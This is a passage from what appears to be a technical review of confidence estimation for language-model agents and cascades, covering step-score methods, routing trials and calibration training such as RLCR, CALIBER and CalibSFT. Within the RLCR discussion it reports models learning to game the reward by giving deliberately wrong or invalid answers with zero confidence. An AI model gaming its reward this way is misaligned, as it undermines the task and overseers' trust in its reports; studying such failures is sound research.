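The altered history contained the correct value, but the grid still held the wrong one. Removing signs of an error made matters worse when its effects remained. This could not happen in the running-total task, which had no environment outside the conversation. Pakhomov and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their result suggests a risk for any score based on the history alone. An agent could be justifiably confident in a history that looks clean and still fail because of an error that the history no longer shows.

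### Combining step scores without multiplying

Two methods replace the product with a score that takes account of the rest of the run. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to uncertainty at steps where the agent seems to have gone off track. If Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i and Wᵢ is its weight, the score for a run of N steps is

U = √( (1/N) Σ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)² )

The step uncertainty comes from token probabilities, although the formula would also work with other scores. To set the weights, a small language model measures how far the agent's work has drifted from the question and how poorly each observation matches the action before it. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from measurements, then estimates whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or badly off course. The researchers trained it on hand-labelled examples.

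SAUP was tested on agents that used Wikipedia or web search to answer questions from MMLU, HotpotQA and StrategyQA. Questions in the last two require several pieces of information each. The table gives AUROCs for the best score designed for a single answer, SAUP's formula with equal weights, and SAUP itself.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Best single-answer score | Equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
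| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.669 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

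The weights helped a lot on StrategyQA, which had only 229 questions, and much less elsewhere. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, equal weights did slightly better. P(True), the only form of self-report in the comparison, was never the best single-answer score. The method needs hand-labelled runs, which is a serious limitation for an operator with a new workload. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights may not generalise well to very complex settings.

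*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) avoids hand labels by adding a term for uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent is uncertain which of two files to edit at step 3, picks one, and edits it with high confidence at step 4. A score for step 4 alone would show low uncertainty, even though the edit depends on the uncertain choice at step 3. In theory, the inherited part is the mutual information between the current decision and each earlier one, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. Computing it exactly would require exploring every path the agent might have taken.

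UProp uses sampling to estimate how much uncertainty each step inherits from earlier steps. At each step the agent proposes ten decisions, and the software picks one at random to continue the run. The more the ten proposals differ, the more uncertainty the next step inherits. The software repeats the whole run ten times and averages the results.

Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven existing scores, which they averaged over the steps of the same sampled runs. Across five models, UProp's mean AUROC was 0.771 on a set of Linux tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative, and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.593. Removing the inherited term lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. That drop probably overstates the term's contribution, because on four of the five models the version without it did worse than an average of the same kind of step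 uncertainty.

These gains are modest for the amount of computation required. With the default settings, a ten-step run requires about 1,000 sampled decisions instead of ten, which would eliminate the savings of most cascades. Duan and colleagues found that UProp usually kept its lead with fewer samples, but it still has to repeat the run several times. Lin and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when an agent sends messages or deletes files, because each repetition changes the environment.

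Neither method produces a probability that the run will succeed. Both adjust for the number of steps so that long and short runs are comparable, but this removes information a router needs. SAUP gives a run of 5 steps and a run of 50 the same score if their steps have the same uncertainty and weights. But if each step independently has a 95% chance of success and a single failed step makes the whole run fail, the short run succeeds 77% of the time and the long one 8%.

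## Routing trials that ask the model for its confidence

A single question has no step confidences to combine, so trials can directly measure every quantity in the cascade formulas. But many trials take confidence from token probabilities or repeated samples, so they are only indirect evidence about self-reports.

### Grading mathematics conversations at Khan Academy

Burleigh's trial at Khan Academy, an online education provider, asked the model to state its confidence. In some of Khan Academy's high-school mathematics tests, a student solves a problem and then explains their thinking to a chatbot for up to four turns. A grader decides whether the conversation meets a given criterion. Burleigh used 1,200 conversations about four problems, which gave 2,100 yes-or-no decisions, and counted the majority vote of three experts as correct. All three experts agreed on 90% of the decisions.

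Three small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) graded every decision. With extended reasoning off, each wrote at most 25 words of reasoning, then its grade, then its confidence. A large model from each family (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the same decisions with extended reasoning on. Burleigh then simulated a cascade within each family.

Students met the criterion in only a quarter of the decisions, so a grader that always answered "not met" would be right 75% of the time. The study therefore measures agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for that grader and 1 for perfect agreement. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's, and tested it on the same decisions used to choose it.

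| Family | AUROC of stated confidence | Kappa, small model | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model | Escalated | Cost saved | Median delay, cascade vs. large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.857 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | 76% | 2.1 s vs. 5.3 s |
| GPT | 0.757 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | 49% | 1.2 s vs. 3.4 s |
| Gemini | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | 81% | 1.6 s vs. 9.1 s |

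The Claude cascade had the best confidence signal. Haiku's confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042, and its AUROC was higher than any Burleigh found in earlier work on stated confidence, where GPT-4 reached 0.627 and newer models 0.7 to 0.8. The cascade's loss of 0.017 in kappa was not distinguishable from zero, although the 95% confidence interval allows a loss of up to 0.039. However, most of the 76% saving came from Haiku being cheap and nearly as accurate as Opus. Haiku alone would have saved 83% and still agreed with the experts slightly more than GPT-5.4 did. Routing on stated confidence recovered about half of the small gap between Haiku and Opus.

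The Gemini cascade graded worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, by 0.026, and here the confidence interval excludes zero. Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, and it reported 99 or 100 in 87% of them. These values still carried some information, although Burleigh calls them uninformative. The cascade closed 61% of the kappa gap between the two Gemini models, while escalating a random 13% of decisions would have closed roughly 13%. The few answers with lower confidence were much worse, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.83 for the rest. But after those were escalated, the remaining answers had nearly identical confidence values, so no threshold could bring the cascade close enough to the large model. The trial doesn't establish that the Gemini cascade lost more than the Claude cascade, because the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap.

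GPT-5.4 nano's confidence took 36 different values, but the cascade still had to escalate 47% of decisions, which used up half of the possible saving. This was probably mainly because nano's confidence was worse than Haiku's at ranking answers, and because nano was much less accurate than GPT-5.4, so the cascade had more errors to catch. Burleigh attributes the result to underconfidence, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, since a lower threshold would have corrected for it.

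Delay matters here because the chatbot can't reply until the grade arrives. All three cascades cut the median delay by more than 60%, but a student whose conversation is escalated waits for both models. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 8.2 seconds in the Claude cascade, compared with 14.8 seconds for Opus alone. For GPT, this figure fell only from 11.2 to 10.5 seconds.

All three small models were less confident when the experts disagreed, which suggests that their confidence partly reflects how hard a decision is. But their confidence poorly predicted which of the disputed decisions they got right. Haiku's AUROC fell from 0.876 on unanimous decisions to 0.620 on split ones, and Flash-Lite's fell from 0.720 to 0.512, almost chance. Some of the drop must come from the labels, since a two-to-one vote is a weak standard of correctness. Escalating difficult decisions helped only partly: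 on the 139 that Haiku escalated, Opus raised kappa from 0.211 to 0.471, far below its overall kappa of 0.819.

With the same prompt and the same decisions, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.678 to 0.857 depending on the model, so a confidence prompt that works for one small model may not work for another. The study covers seven criteria on four mathematics problems and one wording of the confidence question, so it can't show how much the result depends on the task or the prompt.

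### Stated probabilities on easier and harder judgments

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, shows how a change of task affects stated confidence. It tested language models as judges, mainly on deciding which of two responses to a prompt is better. The models gave a verdict and a probability for each option, with no explanation. A model's self-reported confidence is the probability it gave the option it chose.

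The study is mainly about JEV, a commercial service that generates no text and returns only a verdict and a probability for each option. Its confidence is therefore a computed label probability, not a stated one. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 Astra, the large model in the study, costs $12.18. On RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly ordinary preferences, JEV and GPT-6 were both right 92.5% of the time. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out whether a solution is correct, JEV was right 78.6% of the time and GPT-6 93.1%.

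Li and colleagues built cascades from JEV and from several inexpensive models that stated their probabilities, with GPT-6 as the large model in each. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They chose each threshold on 96 pairs, allowing a loss of up to two percentage points, and tested it on 1,610 others. In the table, accuracy is relative to GPT-6 alone, and cost is a share of GPT-6's fee.

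| First model | RewardBench: accepted | Accuracy (points) | Cost | JudgeBench: accepted | Accuracy (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (label probability) | 75% | +1.3 | 27% | 35% | −0.7 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (stated) | 48% | −0.1 | 62% | 8% | −0.7 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (stated) | 97% | +0.5 | 14% | 80% | −4.4 | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (stated) | 88% | +1.2 | 16% | 63% | −7.4 | 39% |
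| Qwen3 32B (stated) | 23% | +0.2 | 79% | 4% | −0.4 | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (stated) | 55% | +0.3 | 45% | 20% | −0.4 | 81% |

On RewardBench, every cascade that used stated confidence was about as accurate as GPT-6 or slightly better, and saved 21% to 86% of the cost. On JudgeBench, each of them either saved less than a fifth of the cost or lost more than four points of accuracy. The Qwen models ran locally, so their costs leave out computing. These results are limited evidence about self-reported confidence because only 32 of the pairs used to choose thresholds came from JudgeBench, so some thresholds may have been poor choices for it. The small models were also much less accurate on JudgeBench, and a cascade can't keep many answers from a model that is often wrong, however good its confidence is.

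Unreliable confidence was part of the problem for some models. Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't change which is better, so a judge whose verdict flips should have been unsure. GPT-6 flipped on 23 pairs, never with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. But 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's flips and 70% of Qwen3.5's came with confidence of at least 0.9. Averaging over both orders raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5's confidence from 0.692 to 0.833, but required a second call.

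GPT-6, the most expensive model, gave the best stated confidence. From a single call, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench and 0.907 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.875 and 0.745 for JEV's label probabilities. GPT-6's JudgeBench figure is based on only 24 errors. It does show that self-reported confidence can still separate right from wrong answers on harder judgments, but a cascade needs the cheap model's confidence to do this. GPT-6's confidence would be useful in the last stage, for deciding when to involve a person, but the study did not test that.

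### Where the JEV cascade's signal fails

On the test pairs as a whole, JEV's cascade escalated 31.5% and scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6, at 41% of the cost. Li and colleagues then ran it live on 570 pairs from two new workloads on which JEV was weak, choosing a stricter threshold for each from 100 labelled pairs. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, although JEV alone scored 76.1%. To do so it escalated 74% of the pairs, which reduced the saving to about a quarter. When the first model has low accuracy, the benefit of even a well-chosen threshold is mostly that it prevents errors, not that it saves money.

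JEV's confidence was a weaker signal of correctness when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style than the right one. RM-Bench provides right and wrong answers to each prompt in plainer and more elaborate styles. The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.870 when the right answer was more elaborate, 0.839 when the styles matched and 0.764 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among pairs with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 5% when the styles matched and 17% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A fixed threshold of 0.9 therefore let through errors in that band at more than three times the rate, and an operator could not have noticed this from the confidence scores.

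Confidence was not a useful routing signal on a sample of 200 longer responses, where the judge had to decide without a reference whether a text contained false claims. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.498. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56% of the labels, but its stated confidence averaged 0.96. Errors in the labels could explain part of this, as they did elsewhere in the study, but a router using either score would have accepted most verdicts even though the judges did barely better than chance.

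### Confidence computed from answer probabilities

Other trials of the same kind of cascade take confidence from the probabilities of the possible answers. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of a small model's two most likely multiple-choice answers. They paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and ran them on three benchmarks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. This gave 72 configurations, counting each model, benchmark and language separately.

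They measured whether low confidence identifies errors that the large model corrects. The table compares escalation by low confidence with random escalation when half of all questions go to the large model. Ranges span the three families.

| Task | Mean AUROC for errors the large model corrects | Gain over random escalation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
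| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

On the knowledge and reasoning questions, the small models were often wrong even in the fifth of answers they were most confident about, with error rates of 63% for Qwen, 77% for Gemma and 86% for Llama. Both models in a pair failed on about two thirds of the questions, which limits the accuracy of any cascade. Even so, a perfect router with the same budget would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy. Routing on confidence reached only 20% to 25%, because it kept many of the small models' wrong answers that the large models could have corrected.

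A single threshold also produced different escalation rates across languages. When half of all questions were escalated to the large model, the average rate was 44% for English and 53% for Bangla, and in one setting two languages differed by 30 percentage points. Accuracy in English was 1.4 points lower than it would have been with equal rates, though equal rates made little difference to overall accuracy. Hossen and colleagues did not test stated confidence, but any score that tends to be higher in one language could have the same effect.

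Stronger models give better results with a similar signal, at least on familiar questions. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (Chen, Chen and Yen, 2026) combined the probability of the chosen answer with a classifier trained on the small model's internal activations. On MMLU, a cascade from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 83.2%, compared with 83.6% for the large model alone, and used 36% less computation. On GPQA, a much harder set of graduate-level science questions, it used only 4% less. The classifier let the small model keep only 21 of 448 questions. The small model answered 14 of those correctly, twice its overall success rate, so the signal was still informative, but there were very few questions the small model could answer reliably. The reported savings also seem to leave out the small model's computation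 on escalated questions. If the small model uses 8/70 as much computation per question as the large one, the GPQA cascade would use about 7% more than the large model alone.

Mudgal (2026) reports in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that token probabilities carry no usable signal for very small models. The study measured token entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one next token. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, average entropy was below 0.01 bits and was the same for right and wrong answers. Disagreement among five sampled answers did vary. Using it to decide when to escalate from SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, to the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini raised accuracy from 15% to 65% on two sets of science questions.

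These results need caution because each combination had only 20 to 50 questions. Some of the small models also scored between 0% and 8% on a task with two options, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that the software often failed to read their answers. The entropy figures are hard to reconcile with the sampling. In one example, a model gives the answer D with an entropy of zero, yet five samples produce D, A, B, D and C. A model with more than 99.9% of its probability on D would almost never produce those samples. The study reports no comparison with random escalation, so the 50-point gain may largely reflect how much better Phi-3.5-mini is. Mudgal found no such benefit for Gemma 3 1B, which tended to give the same wrong answer every time.

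That last failure applies to every signal in these trials. If a model makes an error consistently, with high probability and high stated confidence, the router cannot distinguish it from a right answer.

### Whether leading models decline to guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tracks how often this happens with a test of factual questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions with open answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* includes a figure that the firm calls the hallucination rate:

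guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The rate covers only the questions the model did not get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

Guessing rates differ widely among leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), from November, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. The rate was 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Developers can evidently change the rate a lot between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those two figures come from the previous set of questions, so the difference between 51% and 59% doesn't show that the newer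 Astra guesses more.

A model with a low guessing rate can still get a larger share of its answers wrong than a model that guesses more often. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of 8%. Suppose a model like that gets 200 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on 8% of the other 800. It gives 264 answers, of which 76% are right. A model that gets 750 right and guesses on 59% of the other 250 gives about 898 answers, of which 84% are right.

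A router could treat a refusal as a request to escalate. The share of the model's failures this would catch, s in the cascade formulas, is at most one minus the guessing rate, or 41% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 96% for Gemini 4 Argon. The router would also unnecessarily escalate questions that the model would have got right but declined. The benchmark can't measure the share of these questions, f, because a refusal leaves no answer to grade.

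Even when f is known, refusals give the operator only one pair of s and f, fixed by how the developer trained the model, whereas graded confidence lets the operator choose a pair along a curve by moving the threshold. Refusals also don't rank the answers the model does give, which are the ones a cascade has to sort.

A model can be very bad at declining questions it can't answer and still state confidence that is excellent for routing. For example, it might answer every question, guessing when it doesn't know, but state 20% on the guesses and 95% on the rest. GPT-6 Astra guessed on half of the facts it didn't know, yet its stated probabilities ranked its verdicts well in Li and colleagues' study. The two results come from different tasks and effort settings, so this is only suggestive. Conversely, when a model declines its hardest questions, the remaining ones are more alike in difficulty,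 and its confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

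## Experiments that train a model to report its confidence

The routing trials used each model's confidence without training the model to report it, and some of it was poor. An operator who can change the small model's weights can instead train it on a record of which of its answers were right.

### Training with confidence tokens

Chuang and colleagues train confidence tokens with a method they call Self-REF. Software adds the appropriate token to each of the small model's answers to a set of training questions. The researchers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on these labelled answers so that it becomes more likely to produce them.

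Fine-tuning on a wrong answer followed by the unconfident token would teach the model to doubt that answer, but also to give it more often. The researchers therefore mask wrong answers so that their tokens don't count toward the training loss. The model then learns only to put the unconfident token after a wrong answer. It still learns both the answer and the confident token when the answer is right. Without masking, cascades were less accurate on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions.

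The trial used models from 2024. The small model was Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and the large one was Llama 3 70B. The table gives the smallest share of questions that Llama 3 8B had to escalate to the 70B model for the cascade to be about as accurate as the 70B model alone.

| Confidence signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
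| Yes-or-no question | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Token probabilities | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Token probabilities after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence token | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

A figure of 100% means the cascade saved nothing. With the confidence token, the cascade could keep the small model's answers to 61% of MMLU questions. Mistral 7B did worse and had to escalate 50% to 75% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

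Part of the gain comes from better answers rather than better confidence. The researchers fine-tuned only the small model on the task, so it could pick up knowledge that the large one lacked. The stated confidence came from prompting alone, so the fairest comparison is with token probabilities after fine-tuning. On MMLU, the small model had to escalate 39% of questions using the confidence token, against 90% using token probabilities, though the 39% rose to 70% when the model was trained on OpenbookQA instead. On GSM8K, the only one of the four benchmarks that isn't multiple choice, the gap was much smaller, at 65% against 70%.

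The best router was not always the best calibrated. On MMLU, the fine-tuned token probabilities had a clearly better Brier score than the confidence token (0.206 against 0.320), but they required more than twice as many escalations. The paper's calibration figures should be treated with some caution, because on GSM8K it reports an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400 for the confidence token. An ECE that low indicates good calibration, but a well-calibrated score can't have a Brier score much above 0.25. The escalation shares don't depend on these figures.

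### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and reporting doubt doesn't increase the reward.

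Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence q after its answer and loses the squared error:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

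p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting the true probability. If p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, reporting 0.9 gives 0.27, and reporting 1 gives 0.20. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

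Changing the reward can easily remove that second property. If the reward were only the penalty −(q − z)², a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, can cause the same problem even if the reward for correctness is kept. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than an honest attempt.

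On a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the model trained with the squared error was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse in this way and was only slightly worse than RLCR.

The derivation identifies the best report but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs to read. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. The last three columns of the table show averages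 over six other benchmarks.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

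The model trained only for correctness almost always reported high confidence, which makes its reports useless to a router. RLCR fixed this with little loss of accuracy. It also did better than the classifier, a second 7B model that the operator would have to run after every answer.

On the other benchmarks, RLCR's AUROC held up much better than its calibration. Its average ECE of 0.21 combines overconfidence on some benchmarks with underconfidence on others. The model must have been overconfident on SimpleQA, where it was right only 12% of the time and its ECE was 0.34. It must have been underconfident on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, where it was right 91% of the time and its ECE was 0.30. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore keep too many answers on SimpleQA and escalate too many on CommonsenseQA. AUROC also varied, at 0.73 on trivia but only 0.55 on GPQA, which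 is barely better than chance.

Training on mathematics instead gave weaker results. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects, while the separate classifier reached 0.78 on mathematics. The researchers raised RLCR's figures to 0.78 and 0.66 by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1. But accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model put arbitrary numbers in the answer field of non-mathematical questions. Adding a line to the prompt raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

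The results also depend on the base model. When the researchers repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, both models reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA.

Writing out the uncertainty analysis also costs money. RLCR's responses to HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness. In a cascade, the extra tokens would raise k, the relative cost of a small-model answer. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis cut its responses to 113 tokens and raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's 0.37. Even the longer responses are short compared with the traces that current reasoning models write. The reward needs only an outcome that software can check, so developers can also apply it to whole agent runs.

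### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

RLCR trains a model to give one estimate, after the answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can usefully estimate two probabilities. Before reasoning, it can estimate how often it solves questions like this one. Afterwards, it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts. It should report 0.30 before reasoning on every attempt, but afterwards it should report high confidence on the three successes and low confidence on the seven failures.

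CALIBER trains the model to report both numbers. The target for the first is the success rate over all attempts at the question in that training step. The target for the second is 1 if that attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the sum of a squared-error score for each number, a point for a right answer, and a point for following the format.

The first number was hard to train. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same question. The target for the first number is the same for every attempt, so the rewards differ little unless the model reports different numbers. The model soon reported only a handful of different values. The researchers solved this by training the first number alone, for 400 steps on a 7B model and 100 steps on a 30B model, before adding the other rewards.

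The experiment compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, including RLCR; CoCA, in which the model reports its confidence before answering; and DCPO, which uses a mixture of the two targets. Each method trained a model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives results on held-out problems of the same kind. For CALIBER, it uses the confidence reported after the answer.

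| When the model reports | Target | 7B: ECE | AUROC | 30B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After (RLCR) | own correctness | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After | success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After (DCPO) | mixture | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before (CoCA) | success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Both (CALIBER) | one for each | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

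The CoCA result for the 30B model shows that a predictor can be calibrated but useless. Its ECE of 0.023 is nearly the best in the table, but its AUROC is close to chance because the model reports almost the same confidence for every problem.

CALIBER was clearly better with the 7B model. With the 30B model, its advantage in calibration was tiny, and RLCR and DCPO ranked answers slightly better. On GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which were unlike the training problems, CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of six comparisons. On GPQA, for example, the 30B model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.130 with RLCR. But training the model to report the success rate once, after the answer, gave a higher AUROC than CALIBER in five of the six. CALIBER therefore seems most useful to operators who have to set a threshold without graded examples, since those who can tune the threshold gain little from it.

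Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two targets swapped. Its ECE was higher than CALIBER's in all six comparisons on the unfamiliar benchmarks, which supports matching each target to the time of the report. On the mathematics problems, though, the swapped version of the 7B model was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER.

An estimate before reasoning would be especially useful to a router, which could escalate a question the model is unlikely to answer correctly without waiting for a long reasoning trace. The researchers do not report how well CALIBER's first estimate predicts success, but they do report how much the model revised it. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong, so the revisions were in the right direction but small. A related method, *RL-ARC*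 (2026), has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning process and its answer.

### Reports bunched at a few high values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence reports that the model makes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses reported confidence below 0.5, and the reported values clustered near the top of the scale even when the answer was wrong.

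They prove that this bunching slows learning. Suppose that in a given situation the model reports value i with probability πᵢ, that this report has expected reward uᵢ, and that the average reward is J. The gradient that adjusts the model's preference for value i is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

If the model should report 0.30 but does so only once in 1,000 attempts, the gradient is at most 0.001, however good that report would be. These experiments use eight attempts per question, so the chance that at least one of them reports 0.30 is less than 1%.

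After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still varied too little with problem difficulty. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on the hard MinervaMath problems than on an easier set from MATH, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. Wang and colleagues also say that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, yet across their eight mathematics benchmarks it was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Bunching therefore seems to limit the gains from reinforcement learning without preventing them.

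The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 20% of the time, right responses get 0.60 and wrong ones get 0.10. The average target is still 0.20, since 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20, but right responses always have higher targets than wrong ones.

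For many questions, the model's answers are either all correct or all wrong, so 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore draw equal numbers of responses for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. As in Self-REF, the model learns to reason and answer only from correct responses, but it learns to report confidence from both correct and incorrect ones.

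Adding CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. With RLCR, the AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.824 to 0.863 and the ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086. On eight benchmarks of general questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713, while the ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612. Generating the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR, but developers can reuse the data for several training runs.

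The study includes a routing trial on 4,828 mathematics questions, with Qwen3-8B as the small model and Qwen3.7-Flash as the large one. The researchers used half the questions to choose a threshold and the other half to test it, and repeated this with ten random splits. They limited the share of questions on which the cascade would keep a wrong answer from the small model when the large model would have been right. This measure ignores errors that both models make, so it is close to the measure that the theory recommends, the gain from escalating. The table gives results for a limit of 2%. In the ReDoubt method, the developer first trains the model to answer and then trains only its confidence.

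| Method | Escalated | Escalated with CalibSFT | Large-model tokens saved | Saved with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 45.9% | 39.2% | 23.3% | 36.1% |
| ReDoubt | 43.1% | 36.3% | 27.1% | 42.1% |
| CoCA | 98.7% | 51.2% | 0.6% | 33.1% |
| DCPO | 82.9% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 43.5% |

All eight cascades were about as accurate as the large model, which scored 82.6%. The CoCA and DCPO results show how bunched confidence scores harm a router. Without CalibSFT, both cascades escalated exactly as many questions under a 1% limit as under a 2% limit, probably because so many answers had the same confidence that the next threshold down would have let through too many errors at once.

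The savings are smaller than the escalation rates suggest. With RLCR alone, the cascade kept 54% of the questions on the small model but reduced the large model's token use by only 23%, because the escalated questions were the ones on which the large model writes most. The figures also exclude the small model's reasoning on every question. The trial has no cascade based on the confidence of untrained Qwen3-8B, so it measures what CalibSFT adds to other training but doesn't measure the value of confidence training as a whole.

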